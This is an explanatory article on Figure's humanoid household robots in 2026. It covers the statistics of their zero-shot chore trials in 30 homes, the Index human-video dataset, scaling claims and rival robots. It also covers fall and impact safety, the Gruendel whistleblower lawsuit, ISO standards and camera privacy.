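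Toyota's team followed most of this advice on a large scale. It tested policies for two robot arms at a table, on jobs that ranged from turning a mug upright to coring and slicing an apple. For each real-world task, the team ran every policy 50 times under each set of conditions, 1,800 runs in total. An image laid over the camera view helped staff put objects back in the same positions, and the judges did not know which policy controlled the robot. Some tests used new objects or a different robot station. Other staff re-checked about a quarter of the runs and disagreed with the original judgement of success in 2.3% of them. The team published its raw results as a dataset in the Dryad repository.

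Even with 50 runs, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points in each direction for a policy that succeeds half the time. The TRI LBM Team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise because they use too few trials. It also notes that a success rate depends heavily on how difficult the testers make the task. A 90% success rate for the living room would therefore mean little unless Figure also described how many toys there were and where they could land.

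Measured against this guidance, the March video and the post that came with it leave out nearly everything:

| What the guidance asks for | What Figure published in March |
|---|---|
| A definition of success, written in advance | A list of eight abilities, with no rule for when the room counts as tidy |
| The number of runs | Nothing |
| The starting conditions and how they varied | One arrangement, visible in the film |
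| A description of failures | Nothing |
| A fair comparison with another policy | None |
| Tests with new objects or in new places | None |

Figure claimed in its post that Helix 02 had gained these skills from new data alone. That is a research claim, and it calls for a controlled comparison. It would be unfair to hold every promotional video to the standard that Kress-Gazit and colleagues set for researchers who compare policies, since many of those researchers do not meet it either.

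A basic test of 50 runs in the room from the video and 50 in an unfamiliar one would have taken only 20 hours, at twelve minutes per attempt, including the time to scatter the toys again.

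## May to September 2026: from one bedroom to 30 unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure published much of the information missing from its March video. It ran 420 trials of its new model in 30 homes the robots had never entered, and reported the failures as well as the successes. Before that, it had released one more video and completed a long run of parcel sorting, both using Helix 02, which learned from data recorded in the places where it would work.

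### Two robots make a bed

The video, from May, shows two robots tidying a bedroom in under two minutes. They open doors, hang up clothes, put headphones on a stand, close a book, push a chair under a desk and make the bed together. One also opens a pedal bin while standing on one leg, which is close to the task Nvidia's robot had completed in six of ten trials.

Figure wrote that both robots ran a single learned policy, with no messages between them, no shared planner and no central coordinator. Each robot relied only on its own cameras. This differs from the groceries video of February 2025, in which each robot received written prompts for what to do with a particular object. A comforter is also harder for two robots to handle together than a bag of cookies, because when one robot pulls on its side, the other side moves too. Each robot has to keep adjusting its grip to what the other has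 just done.

Figure says the robots infer each other's intent from motion, but the video can't confirm that. If the robots always started on the same sides of the bed in training and worked in the same order, each could have learned its own half of a routine and timed its moves by the position of the cover. Delaying one robot by ten seconds, or replacing it with a person who starts at the wrong corner, would show which explanation is right.

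The parcel run tested endurance, which a two-minute video cannot show. According to 腾讯科技, a system running Helix 02 did logistics work autonomously for 200 hours, or more than eight days. Fox gives Figure 03's working time as five hours per charge, so the robots must have taken turns or recharged on the job. At 4.05 seconds per parcel, the best average Figure had published for the first Helix, 200 hours of uninterrupted sorting would come to about 178,000 parcels. But parcels arrive at the same station every time, so even a year of sorting would not show how a robot would cope with a new living room.

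### The test in 30 rented homes

Figure released Helix 2.5 on 17 September. Adcock said the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test it. Figure 03 robots tidied toys, folded towels and made beds in these homes. There were 140 trials of each chore, an average of between four and five per home.

Figure called the test zero-shot because it had collected no data in these homes. The robots had learned the three chores from recordings made elsewhere. According to PyTorchKR, the objects were new as well. Staff obtained the toys, towels and bedding separately, an AI model compared them with the objects in the task-specific data, and a person reviewed the result. The sofas, beds and folding surfaces were the homes' own.

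Before each trial, people scattered the toys over the floor, sofa and tables, dropped the towels without arranging them, or messed up the bed. Unlike Toyota's researchers, they did not try to reproduce earlier positions. This is closer to how a family leaves a room, but it means that no two policies were tested on exactly the same mess. Over 140 trials the differences should mostly cancel out, unless the people made easier messes for one policy. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) describes the evaluation as blind, which should have prevented at least some of this bias.

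A trial succeeded only if the robot finished the whole chore:

| Chore | What counted as success | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Toys | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy |
| Towels | All four towels folded and in a basket | 3 minutes per towel |
| Bed | Both pillows and both upper corners of the cover in the top third of the bed, with the cover spread flat | 1 minute for each pillow and each side of the cover |

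If somebody had to step in for safety, the testers ended the trial and counted it as a failure. The time limits were generous, so a robot that ran out of time had probably got stuck. In a clip that 智东西 describes, the robot put the toys away in about a minute and a half, when a trial with 14 toys would have allowed 14 minutes. It folded four towels in just over five minutes, with a limit of twelve.

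Each chore had its own policy, which Figure froze before the trials and used in all 30 homes. The three policies started from one pretrained model, but PyTorchKR points out that this is different from having one policy that can do all three chores. To make the bed and then put the toys away, the robot would need a person or another program to switch policies.

These rules meet several standards that researchers had set for robot tests and that the March video did not meet. Figure defined success, gave the number of trials, varied the starting conditions and compared the policy with another one, but it did not have an outsider run the test.

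### Why toys had the lowest score

极客公园 reports 94 successes for beds, 87 for towels and 56 for toys, each out of 140. The total was 237 out of 420, or 56%.

Toy tidying, at 40%, is the chore closest to the March video. If n trials are independent and a share p of them succeed, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.4 and n = 140, this comes to 8 percentage points, so the robot's true success rate in such homes was probably between 32% and 48%. The same formula gives 54% to 70% for towels and 59% to 75% for beds. Those two ranges overlap too much to tell which chore was easier, but toys were clearly harder than either.

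However, trials in the same home are not independent. All the toy trials in one flat share a carpet, a sofa and a set of lamps. If a dark toy is hard to make out against that carpet, it will be hard to make out every time, and a fifth trial there adds less information about homes in general than a first trial somewhere else would. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the variance (the square of the uncertainty) by

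1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of trials per home, about 4.7 for each chore. ρ is 0 if results from the same home are no more alike than results from different homes, and 1 if every trial in a home ends the same way. If ρ is 0.3, which is a guess, the range for toys widens to between 28% and 52%. If ρ is 1, the 140 trials give no more information than 30 independent ones, and the range is 22% to 58%. Success rates for each home would make it possible to estimate ρ, but 极客公园 reports only that the robot succeeded at least once in every home.

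The calculation also treats the 30 homes as a random sample of the homes a customer might live in. Figure chose the homes, which were rentals in one part of California, and a wider margin of error does not correct for that.

The low score for toys may be due more to the number of toys than to the difficulty of each one. If a trial has 14 toys and each has the same chance q of ending up in the basket, then q¹⁴ = 0.40, and q is about 94%. The same method gives 89% for each of the four towels. By this rough measure, the robot was better at picking up a toy than at folding a towel, even though it failed more of the toy trials.

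At 94% per toy, the robot would leave an average of about one toy on the floor, which many parents would accept. They would worry more if someone had to stop the robot for safety. The success rate counts either outcome as a failure, so it could understate how useful the robot is, and it is a poor guide to how often the robot is dangerous.

To succeed in 90% of trials instead of 40%, the robot would have to handle each toy correctly 99.2% of the time, failing on fewer than one in a hundred instead of about six. In real homes, the failures probably cluster rather than spread evenly across toys. For example, the robot may fail every time a toy has rolled under a cabinet. If so, Figure could improve the results a lot by solving a few specific problems.

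In September the robot only had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, and in the clip that 智东西 describes, a person handed it the basket. The March chore was much broader, as the robot also wiped a table, threw a pillow and turned off the television. If the robot succeeded at each of those three extra tasks 80% of the time in an unfamiliar home, adding them to the toys would lower its success rate for the whole job from 40% to about 20%.

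The September footage shows the robot recovering from mistakes. It missed the last toy on its first attempt, changed the angle of its hand and tried again. 腾讯科技 describes robots stepping back to reposition, changing their stance and walking around the bed to finish from the other side. A robot that only replayed a memorized path could not do this in a room it had never entered.

Adcock posted about four hours of such footage, far more than in any of Figure's earlier home demonstrations. But at the pace shown in the clips, the successful toy and towel trials alone would have taken more than eight hours. Unless the robot was usually much faster or Figure sped up the footage, it cannot include every trial, so viewers can't use it to check the count of 237.

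### Index, and what people film for it

Figure attributes most of the improvement to Index, its dataset of recorded human activity. Project Go-Big began this effort in 2025 with homes owned by Brookfield, whereas Index recruits the public. Figure tested a phone app for four months without announcing its purpose, then launched it openly in August 2026. According to 智东西's *Figure正式发布Index* (2026), people earn money by filming their own chores or jobs from a first-person view. They can also use the platform to hire someone to do their housework while recording it.

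The videos pass through five stages before training. Software first discards those with technical faults, poor image quality or irrelevant content. Reviewers then check samples for cheating, because people paid per upload have a reason to submit the same chore twice. The third stage removes clips that are too similar to ones already in the dataset. Quotas keep common tasks from crowding out rare ones, and finally each remaining video gets text labels at several levels of detail.

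The reason for this trouble is variety. 张 (2026) argues in *机器人开始向更多人类买数据* that picking up a cup ten thousand times in one room is worth much less to a general model than picking one up once in each of ten thousand kitchens, shops and warehouses. By Figure's count, a thousand hours of Index contain on average 373 different tasks, 1,146 kinds of handled object and 116 places. That is fewer than nine hours per place on average, whereas a teleoperated robot in a laboratory could record all thousand hours in one room.

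Yao Maoqing, who heads a Chinese company that runs a similar platform, told Zhang that the industry had far too much data on folding clothes and now needed trades such as plumbing, car repair and hairdressing. Yao sells such data, which gives Yao an interest in saying this, but the claim fits the quotas in Figure's own process.

Index grew quickly over the autumn. *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore* (Koetsier, 2026) gives the September numbers, and *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (Koetsier, 2026) gives the November numbers, which came from a company meeting.

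| | August | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 16 million | – | 37.5 million |
| Countries | 108 | – | 112 |
| People using it each week | 44,000 | 115,000 | 210,000 |
| New video per second | 30 minutes | 35 minutes | 81 minutes |

The weekly counts may not be strictly comparable, because the first covers active users and the last only people who uploaded something. Fox's number for early autumn, more than 90,000 contributors a week, is lower than Koetsier's. The totals are at least plausible, because 81 minutes of video per second would require 210,000 people to upload about four hours each per week.

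That rate adds up to roughly 117,000 hours a day before filtering. Figure trained the first Helix on 500 hours of teleoperated movement, and Index now takes in that much video about every six minutes. But an hour of video is not equivalent to an hour of teleoperation, which records the exact positions of the robot's joints. A video of someone folding a towel contains no robot movements, which is one reason Helix 2.5 still needed task-specific data.

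Rodney Brooks's objection also still applies, because ordinary video does not record touch. The September test did little to address it, since it involved soft toys, towels and pillows, which tolerate a wide range of grip forces and are easier to handle than wine glasses.

### The same network with and without Index

To measure what Index contributed, Figure trained two sets of policies, one starting from random parameters and the other from the model Figure had pretrained on Index. Both sets had the same architecture, training settings and task-specific data, and Figure tested them in the same kind of trials.

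| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Beds | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Total | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the total without Index as 9%, while PyTorchKR found that the counts in Figure's chart come to 8.3%. The discrepancy hardly matters beside the gap of 48 percentage points, which appeared in all three chores and is far too large to be chance. This result is the strongest evidence in the release. It shows that video of people, most of it filmed far from these homes, can make a humanoid much better at housework.

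It does not show that Index beats the alternatives. Few developers in 2026 would train a household robot from random parameters; they would start from a vision-language model, as Figure did with Helix 02. A policy built that way and given the same task-specific data would be a stronger baseline than the one that scored 8%, and testing it would show how much of the gain requires Index in particular.

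Starting from Index alone may also have made Helix 2.5 worse at understanding indirect requests. The first Helix could connect "the desert item" with a toy cactus because its language network had learned from the web. Helix 2.5 started without such a network and had only Index and its labels. The test in the 30 homes could not show whether it had lost some of that ability, because three policies that each do one chore hardly need to understand such a request.

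It is also unclear what the network learned from Index. 腾讯科技 reports that none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of the dataset, and Figure treats this as a sign that the skill came from broad experience. But at September's rate, 1.9% of a single day's uploads is about 960 hours, twelve times the footage Figure said it used to teach its robot to fold towels in 2025. The benefit could therefore come largely from videos of people doing these same chores. Figure could test this by removing those clips, pretraining again and repeating the trials. If the success rate barely fell, new chores might need very little data of their own, but if it collapsed, each would need its own large supply of human video.

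In Figure's other comparison, Helix 2.5 matched a Helix 02 policy while using half as much task-specific data. Figure described this as halving the cost of specifying a behaviour and widening its range thirtyfold. "Thirtyfold" refers only to the number of homes in the test. This comparison is also less controlled than the one with and without Index, because the two models began their training differently and may differ in other ways.

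It may still be the more important result for the economics of home robots, because it suggests Figure would not have to pay for new recordings in every home.

### Predicting the next movement

Figure's most ambitious claim was that it had found a scaling law, a regular relationship between the amount of human data and the robot model's performance. It pretrained four models on portions of Index. Each portion contained the previous one and was twice as large, so the largest had eight times as much data as the smallest. Figure kept the model size and the later training on robot data the same. It then measured each model's loss, the average error in predicting the robot's next movement in recordings left out of training.

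The loss fell smoothly with each doubling. Figure used the three smaller models to predict the loss of the largest before training it. The prediction was off by 0.54% of the total improvement in loss between the smallest model and the largest.

A made-up example shows how such a prediction can work. Suppose the losses of the three smaller models are 1.000, 0.900 and 0.820. The first doubling reduced the loss by 0.100 and the second by 0.080, or 80% as much. If the third reduction is again 80% of the one before, the loss will fall by 0.064, to 0.756. The total improvement would then be 0.244, and an error of 0.54% of that would be about 0.001. Figure's prediction was therefore very accurate, but it went only one doubling beyond the data. Three doublings are also a short range compared with the several orders of magnitude over which scaling laws for language models hold.

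极客公园 notes that another robotics company, Generalist, announced scaling results for robots in 2025 with its model GEN-0. Figure claims to be the first to measure a scaling law for transfer from people to a humanoid.

A curve like this is very attractive to a company about to spend billions on data and computing, because the company can use it to estimate the benefit of a larger training run before paying for one. But the curve predicts the loss, and a household cares about whether the toys are in the basket. Either might improve without the other, for several reasons.

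The loss is an average over every moment in a recording, and in most moments a small error does no harm, such as when the robot crosses the room or moves its arm through empty air. The fingers may take a fifth of a second to close on a toy. If each toy takes about six seconds, closing the fingers takes up around 3% of the recording, so a model could get much better at the other 97% and still drop as many toys.

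Imitation learners also tend to compound their errors when they act on their own, and a low loss on good demonstrations is a poor predictor of what the robot will do after a mistake.

The loss can even penalize a good decision. If the operator picked up the red block first and the model predicts a movement towards the blue one, the error is large, yet either order clears the floor.

The success rate could also rise faster than the loss falls. By the earlier estimate, the robot puts each toy away 93.7% of the time and completes 40% of its trials. If it put each toy away 97% of the time, it would complete 65% of its trials. Small gains on each step compound over a long chore, so a slowly improving model might become useful quite suddenly.

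Figure could settle this by running all four models in the homes and plotting success against data, as it did in a similar test with parcels in 2025. For Index, the published success rates cover only two amounts of data, none and the amount behind Helix 2.5. Two points cannot show whether the curve is still climbing steeply or has begun to flatten. Testing four models with 140 trials per chore would take 1,680 trials, which would be expensive, but a company with Figure's budget could easily afford it.

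Figure's post was more restrained than some of the publicity around it. According to 腾讯科技, the company wrote that general-purpose humanoids were not a solved problem and called the results first evidence that whole-body skills can transfer from human experience to new places. The experiment varied only the amount of data, so it doesn't show what a larger model would achieve.

### Two critics and the case for Figure

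Koetsier called the result a sixfold jump in performance and said Figure might license its software to other robot makers, as Microsoft did with Windows. Competitors were much less impressed.

Tony Zhao, whose company Sunday Robotics makes a rival home robot, had earlier questioned Figure's plastic dishes. He later wrote that useful work requires both generalization and reliability. Figure's robot succeeded 237 times and failed 183 times. 极客公园 explains that failures matter in a home because a robot may handle fragile things and share the floor with children and pets. A robot also saves its owner little effort if they have to watch it in case it fails.

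Sunday had reported that its model ACT-2 folded 778 of 785 garments without help, or 99.1%. 极客公园 points out that this isn't directly comparable with Figure's 62% for towels, because each of Sunday's attempts was a single garment, while each of Figure's was four towels in a row, all of which had to end up in the basket. If Sunday's robot had to fold four garments for one success, its rate would be about 96%. Figure's rate for one towel would be about 89%.

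Most of the gap therefore remains after the conversion. On these estimates, Figure's robot failed at about one towel in nine and Sunday's at about one garment in 112. Other differences are harder to correct for. A shirt is usually more difficult to fold than a towel, which counts in Sunday's favour. But Sunday's robot has wheels, so it does not have to balance, and folding at a familiar table is easier than folding in a house the robot has just entered. A fair comparison would have both robots fold the same laundry in homes new to them.

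Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the robot motion-control company Synapticon and is now developing humanoid systems, made a more fundamental criticism. He gave Figure credit for publishing its success rates but argued that they prove the opposite of what Figure claims. By his definition, a system generalizes only if it works every time in a new place. A robot that fails in 44% of trials does not meet that definition, and he took this as evidence that imitation learning cannot produce one that does.

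This definition combines how reliable the robot is anywhere with how much reliability it loses in a new home, and the data can partly separate the two. Helix 2.5 did about as well in new homes as Helix 02 did in the place where Helix 02 had learned. If the new homes were the problem, Helix 2.5 should have done much worse than a comparable policy in a familiar place. This suggests the failures came mostly from weaknesses the robot would have had anywhere, such as imperfect grasps, and only partly from unfamiliar surroundings.

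The inference is shaky because Helix 2.5 may be the better model. It might succeed 80% of the time in a home where Figure had collected data, which would mean that working in unfamiliar homes lowers its success rate a great deal. Figure could measure this directly by collecting data in a few of the 30 homes, training another policy on it and seeing how far the success rate rises.

Ensslen's argument is stronger if he means imitation learning from a small set of robot recordings. The policies without Index were trained this way, and they failed in more than nine out of ten trials. Figure responded by adding human experience on a vast scale, but it is still unclear whether adding more will raise 56% to 90% or 99%. 极客公园 thinks that GPT-6, OpenAI's general-purpose model, has raised expectations, because many people in the industry have seen such a model attempt a task it was not trained for,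 notice what went wrong and correct itself. A robot that has learned to connect images with movements might fall short of that standard, repeating a failed movement without working out why it failed. Helix 2.5's second attempt at the last toy is a small counterexample, though changing the angle of a hand requires much less understanding than realizing that the toy is tied to a table leg.

Salvador takes a middle position, seeing progress in adapting to new surroundings but a substantial gap before the housework is dependable. This seems right. Zhao's criticism is fair as a judgement of a product, but Figure was not yet selling one. As a research result, going from 8% to 56% in 30 homes by changing only the pretraining is impressive. Publishing it also exposed Figure to criticism that a company releasing only videos could have avoided.

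### Other robots in homes they had not seen

Physical Intelligence tried this before Figure did. It released π0.5 in April 2025, seventeen months before Helix 2.5, and tested it in three homes that were not in its training data. The robots, which had two arms on a wheeled base, cleaned kitchens, put laundry away and made beds, and sometimes recovered from mistakes.

The two companies' scores are hard to compare. Physical Intelligence mainly measured how much of each chore the robot had completed, so a robot that put away 13 toys out of 14 would score 93%, but it would score zero under Figure's rules. Figure also tested in ten times as many homes, so its average depends less on any one difficult home.

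Physical Intelligence, however, ran the kind of comparison that would help answer Ensslen. It trained versions of π0.5 on data from increasing numbers of places and tested them in new ones. Performance rose with the number of training places, and at about 100 it came close to that of a model trained in the test homes themselves. So for those chores and robots, unfamiliar surroundings had almost stopped being the main obstacle. This supports Figure's general approach, although Physical Intelligence used a different mixture of data, which included recordings from many kinds of robot.

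A wheeled robot does not fall over when it pulls on a duvet, so its designers do not have to solve balance. But its base needs enough open floor to drive and turn. Figure's humanoids had to squeeze between beds and walls, where legs might be useful enough to justify their extra difficulty. The toy chore takes place on mostly open floor, so legs have less chance to help there.

The newer π0.7 handles a wider range of requests than Helix 2.5. It follows varied instructions in unfamiliar places, including for multi-stage jobs that involve kitchen appliances. In one case, a robot folded laundry without having seen the task before, because the model could draw on what other robots had done. This is zero-shot in a stronger sense than Figure's, since each of Figure's three policies had learned its chore from examples on the robot. However, Figure's robots also had to keep their balance, and their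 score counts only finished chores. To choose between the two, a buyer would need to see both robots tidy the same living room with the same toys on the floor.

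## Safety around people, and the lawsuit of November 2025

A household can learn little about the robot's safety from Figure's September success rates, because Figure counted both a safety stop and a forgotten toy as failures. The test was also short for judging safety, since Figure's time limits capped the 420 trials at a total of about 72 hours. After n hours without an injury, the highest injury rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence is about 3/n per hour. Even if the robots hurt nobody in 72 hours, the true rate could therefore have been as high as one injury per 24 hours of work.

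### How a two-legged robot can hurt someone

Most household machines become harmless when somebody cuts the power, but a humanoid falls, because it stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. It could kneel or sit down before the motors switch off, but that takes time and requires a working balance controller, which may be what has failed when someone presses the emergency button.

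A 60 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m up releases about 500 joules when it falls, as much as a 10 kg suitcase dropped from five metres. If it toppled like a rigid pole from a lean of two degrees, it would reach the floor in about 1.4 seconds, and its head would land at roughly 7 metres per second. An adult could usually step out of the way in that time, but a toddler or a sleeping dog probably could not. The robot would land more gently if it bent its knees or broke the fall with its arms.

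Living-room chores make a fall more likely or more dangerous. A bin carried in front of the robot can hide a crawling child from the head cameras, and the bin also blocks the palm camera of any hand gripping it. In March, System 0 received no camera images, so it could respond to a cat between the robot's feet only after the robot touched it. The gap between the sofa and the coffee table leaves no room for the robot to take a step to regain its balance, or for a child there to get out of the way.

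The arms are dangerous even when the robot keeps its balance. A simple estimate of the peak force when a moving hand hits a head is

F = v × √(M × k)

where v is the speed of the hand, k is the stiffness of the contact, and M combines the two masses as 1/(1/m₁ + 1/m₂). Suppose the hand and the part of the arm moving with it act like 2 kg, the head weighs 4.4 kg, and k is 150,000 newtons per metre. At 2 metres per second, the speed assumed earlier for the pillow throw, the force is about 900 newtons. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, sets a limit of 130 newtons for steady pressure on an adult's forehead. To stay below that, the hand would have to move at less than 0.3 metres per second, and a pillow released at that speed would land about 10 cm away.

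A robot that throws pillows must check that nobody is within reach of its arm. Children make this hard because they move fast and change direction without warning. A child running at 2 metres per second covers a metre in half a second. If the robot needs that long to detect the child and stop its arm, it has to start reacting while the child is still more than a metre outside its reach. In a small living room, that may mean stopping very often.

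Learned control adds a further difficulty, because a policy trained to imitate people tidying has no built-in rule against hitting anyone. The people making the recordings probably kept children and pets out of the way, so the policy would have had little chance to learn how to behave around them. Rodney Brooks, the iRobot co-founder who had doubted that humanoids would learn dexterity from video, thinks they are still far from safe in homes. He told Forbes that he would not want a humanoid around his grandchildren, according to *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫* (周, 2026).

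### What Robert Gruendel alleges

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, says the company fired him for raising such dangers internally. He sued on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). The following account is his, and no court has ruled on whether it is true.

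Gruendel had more than 20 years' experience in robot safety, including at Amazon, when he joined Figure in October 2024. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint at length. Gruendel alleges that in his first week he found that the company had no formal safety procedures, no incident-reporting system and no process for assessing the robots' risks. The only other person responsible for workers' safety was a contractor whose experience was in chip manufacturing. Adcock and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved Gruendel's safety roadmap but told him they disliked written product requirements.

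Early in 2025, Adcock asked Gruendel what it would take to put the robots in homes. Gruendel wrote a second roadmap, which 周 describes as focused on detecting nearby objects so the robot would not hit people or other living things. Gruendel says Adcock skipped the meeting about it and never responded to a shorter version. He also alleges that a vice president told him the company would not follow his safety requirements because Adcock "would shoot us if we did it".

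In July 2025 Gruendel measured how hard a Figure 02 could hit. He alleges that the robot moved at "super-human speed" and produced a force twenty times the threshold of pain, which he calculated to be more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. Force in a simple impact is proportional to speed, so by his figures, halving the robot's speed would reduce the force only to around the level that fractures a skull. The robot would have to move at about a twentieth of the test speed to reach the threshold of pain.

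Gruendel also describes malfunctions, in which a robot may move faster than it would when folding towels. In one, a robot punched a refrigerator beside an employee and left a gash about 6 mm deep in the steel door. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post about the complaint, reports a further allegation that a robot came within two feet of kicking a person in the head. Gruendel feared that there were other near misses and that nobody was counting them.

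He told Adcock in a message that the robot could cause "severe permanent injury" and urged Edelberg to move staff away from the machines. He also pressed for an emergency stop. He says Figure cooperated at first but then dropped the effort to have the stop certified, and that somebody removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

Gruendel also alleges that Figure asked him to prepare a safety plan to show investors, then "gutted" it in the month the funding round closed, according to Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls*. He warned colleagues that this could look fraudulent.

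### Figure's answer, and what a court would have to decide

Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025. He says the company cited a "change in business direction". After he sued, a spokesperson told CNBC that Figure had dismissed him for poor performance and called his claims "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court".

The two explanations are hard to reconcile, if Gruendel reports the first one accurately. Poor performance is also hard to reconcile with the $10,000 raise that he says he received the day after the impact test, with a note praising his "continued growth and impact". He says the executive who sent the note later dismissed him. However, companies sometimes award raises on a fixed schedule, and an employee's performance can decline over a summer. Gruendel's LinkedIn post of 30 June may also help Figure, because he wrote that the company's "safety-forward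 approach" put the highest risks first. But the post was about the battery, and he wrote it before the impact test.

The suit rests on three grounds in California law, which the law firm DDG sets out in DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025):

- Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code forbids employers to retaliate against employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is a violation of law.
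- Section 98.6 protects internal complaints about working conditions. If the employer dismisses someone within 90 days of such a complaint, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer can rebut it.
- A common-law rule protects employees whom a company dismisses for upholding important public interests, such as safety at work.

Gruendel's July and August warnings fall within the 90 days, so Figure's evidence about his performance is central to the case. He is seeking lost pay, compensation for damage to his career, and punitive damages, and has asked for a jury trial.

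All three grounds concern the reason for the dismissal. Gruendel could win without proving that the robots were too dangerous for a home, if his belief was reasonable and Figure punished him for voicing it. Figure could win by showing that it had other reasons for dismissing him, even if every measurement in the complaint is correct. Parents may therefore learn nothing about the robot's safety from a verdict. The documents, especially the impact data and any record of near misses, could be more useful if they become public. In early December 2026, more than a year after the filing, Modern Robotics reported that none of the claims had been tested at trial.

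### What Figure 03 changes

The impact test involved Figure 02, whereas the robot in the living room was a Figure 03. The newer robot is softer, with removable, washable textiles over its body, and has a protected battery. A soft surface is less likely to cut or bruise someone, and protecting the battery matters because a battery fire in a home could be worse than a blow from an arm.

The lower weight and padding do much less to soften a fast blow. Figure 03 is 9% lighter than its predecessor. If the arms lost weight in the same proportion, the force of an impact at a given speed would fall by less than 5%, because force depends on the square root of the mass. It also depends on the square root of the stiffness k, which padding reduces. To bring the 900-newton blow in the earlier example down to 130 newtons by padding alone, the covering would have to make the contact about 49 times softer,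 which a thin layer of fabric and foam is unlikely to do.

Detecting people and limiting speed near them would help far more, so the allegation that Adcock ignored the home roadmap matters. The new cameras have a wider view and shorter delay, which should make a child easier to detect in time. But the robot also needs a way to stop the arm that works even when the network choosing its movements has made a mistake. Repeating Gruendel's test on Figure 03, with a child-sized dummy stepping into the arm's path during an ordinary chore, would show whether this works.

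### The standards for home robots

Adcock says consumer sales will wait until Figure has proved the robot safe and reliable. Proving that through test runs alone would be very slow. If 10,000 households each used a robot for two hours a day, the robots would work 7.3 million hours a year. To show that they would cause fewer than one serious injury a year in total, Figure would need about 22 million hours of testing without one. A thousand robots working day and night would take two and a half years to reach that total, and any major change to the software would cast doubt on whether the earlier hours still applied.

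Safety standards avoid part of this problem by requiring the maker to analyse hazards and build in protection before anyone gets hurt. The closest one for a tidying robot is ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2014 for personal care robots. It covers mobile servant robots, which do jobs such as fetching objects. The maker has to identify the hazards, remove them by design where possible, add protective functions for those that remain, and warn users about the rest. The hazards include collisions, instability while carrying a load, and wrong decisions by the robot, so carrying a full toy bin and misjudging a throw would both be relevant. ISO has since drafted a revision that widens the standard to service robots in general.

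ISO 13482 fits robots on wheels better than robots on legs. A servant robot on a stable base can respond to almost any fault by stopping. For a biped, somebody has to specify what a safe stop is, how long the robot may take to get down, and what should happen if the fault is in the balance controller. ISO 25785-1, still in preparation, is meant for robots that have to balance actively. But it covers industrial robots, whose owners can fence off an area and train the staff. Neither safeguard exists in a living room, so a maker could meet ISO 25785-1 and still have to show separately that the robot is safe near a two-year-old.

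Both are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them. A buyer could reasonably ask whether an outside laboratory has certified the robot, against which standard, and for which tasks. A certificate for carrying laundry at walking pace might not cover throwing pillows.

### Cameras in the home

A robot that has to avoid children must keep its cameras on while it moves, even in a bedroom or with a hand in a drawer. In January, a palm camera guided the robot's fingers to a pill. In a home, the same camera would also have filmed the household's medicine.

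Figure 03 can upload its recordings for further training, and developers most need to see a robot's failures in real homes. Reviewers see some of the footage that people film for Index, but those people chose to take part for pay. A home robot's owner can accept the terms, but the babysitter and the children's friends also appear in the recordings.

Technical progress may reduce the need for some of this. Helix 02 would have required extensive filming in each customer's home before it could start work, but Helix 2.5 does not. Figure 02 ran its model on board, and if household robots do the same, an owner could refuse to upload video and still have the robot tidy up. Offering that choice would be a commercial decision for Figure, because each refusal would deprive it of training data.

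Gruendel complained that Figure had no way to track near misses, and in a home the best record of one would be the robot's own video. As a compromise between safety and privacy, the robot could keep footage on board and save only the seconds around an unexpected contact or an emergency stop. The household could then watch the clip before deciding whether to send it, although an investigator would want a rule against the owner deleting it after an injury.

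## October to December 2026: the plan for a robot in every home

In early December 2026 Figure was not yet selling or leasing robots to households. Adcock gave his latest timetable in an interview for the Moonshots podcast, published on 16 November. He hoped a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home "in the next sub six months, perhaps even sooner", but said he could not promise it. Modern Robotics, relying on the trade site Humanoids Daily's account of the interview, puts that at roughly May 2027. Figure would offer the robot to households only after proving it safe and reliable, probably on a lease, and Adcock has given no date for when a family could have one.

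### How the earlier dates turned out

In February 2025, shortly after introducing the first Helix, Adcock said Figure would start testing robots in homes that year. According to The Decoder, this was two years earlier than planned. EMARKETER's *Figure AI to start testing humanoid robots in homes* quotes him as saying that Helix was "advancing faster than any of us anticipated". Figure met the new target in a narrow sense, because a TIME crew filmed a Figure 03 doing chores in Adcock's own house that autumn, with people there to help it.

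The goal for 2026 was much bigger. Metatrends' *Figure’s General Purpose Robot* describes it as putting a robot in a home it has never seen and having it do useful work for days with minimal human intervention. By October, Adcock described his challenge for the year more modestly. 周 quotes him as very confident that a robot could enter an unfamiliar home and do one long job, such as washing a basket of clothes from start to finish or scrambling eggs. In November he still hoped for multi-hour chores within six months, so with a few weeks of the year left, Figure had probably not reached the original goal.

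In the September trials, Figure allowed at most 15 minutes for each trial, and the robots completed 56% of them. Two hours of work would contain at least eight such chores, and a robot would need to succeed at each one about 92% of the time to have an even chance of finishing all eight. It would also have to decide what to do next, whereas each policy in September did only one chore. A household might reasonably accept a robot that finished seven chores out of eight, but not if it got stuck in a doorway during the eighth.

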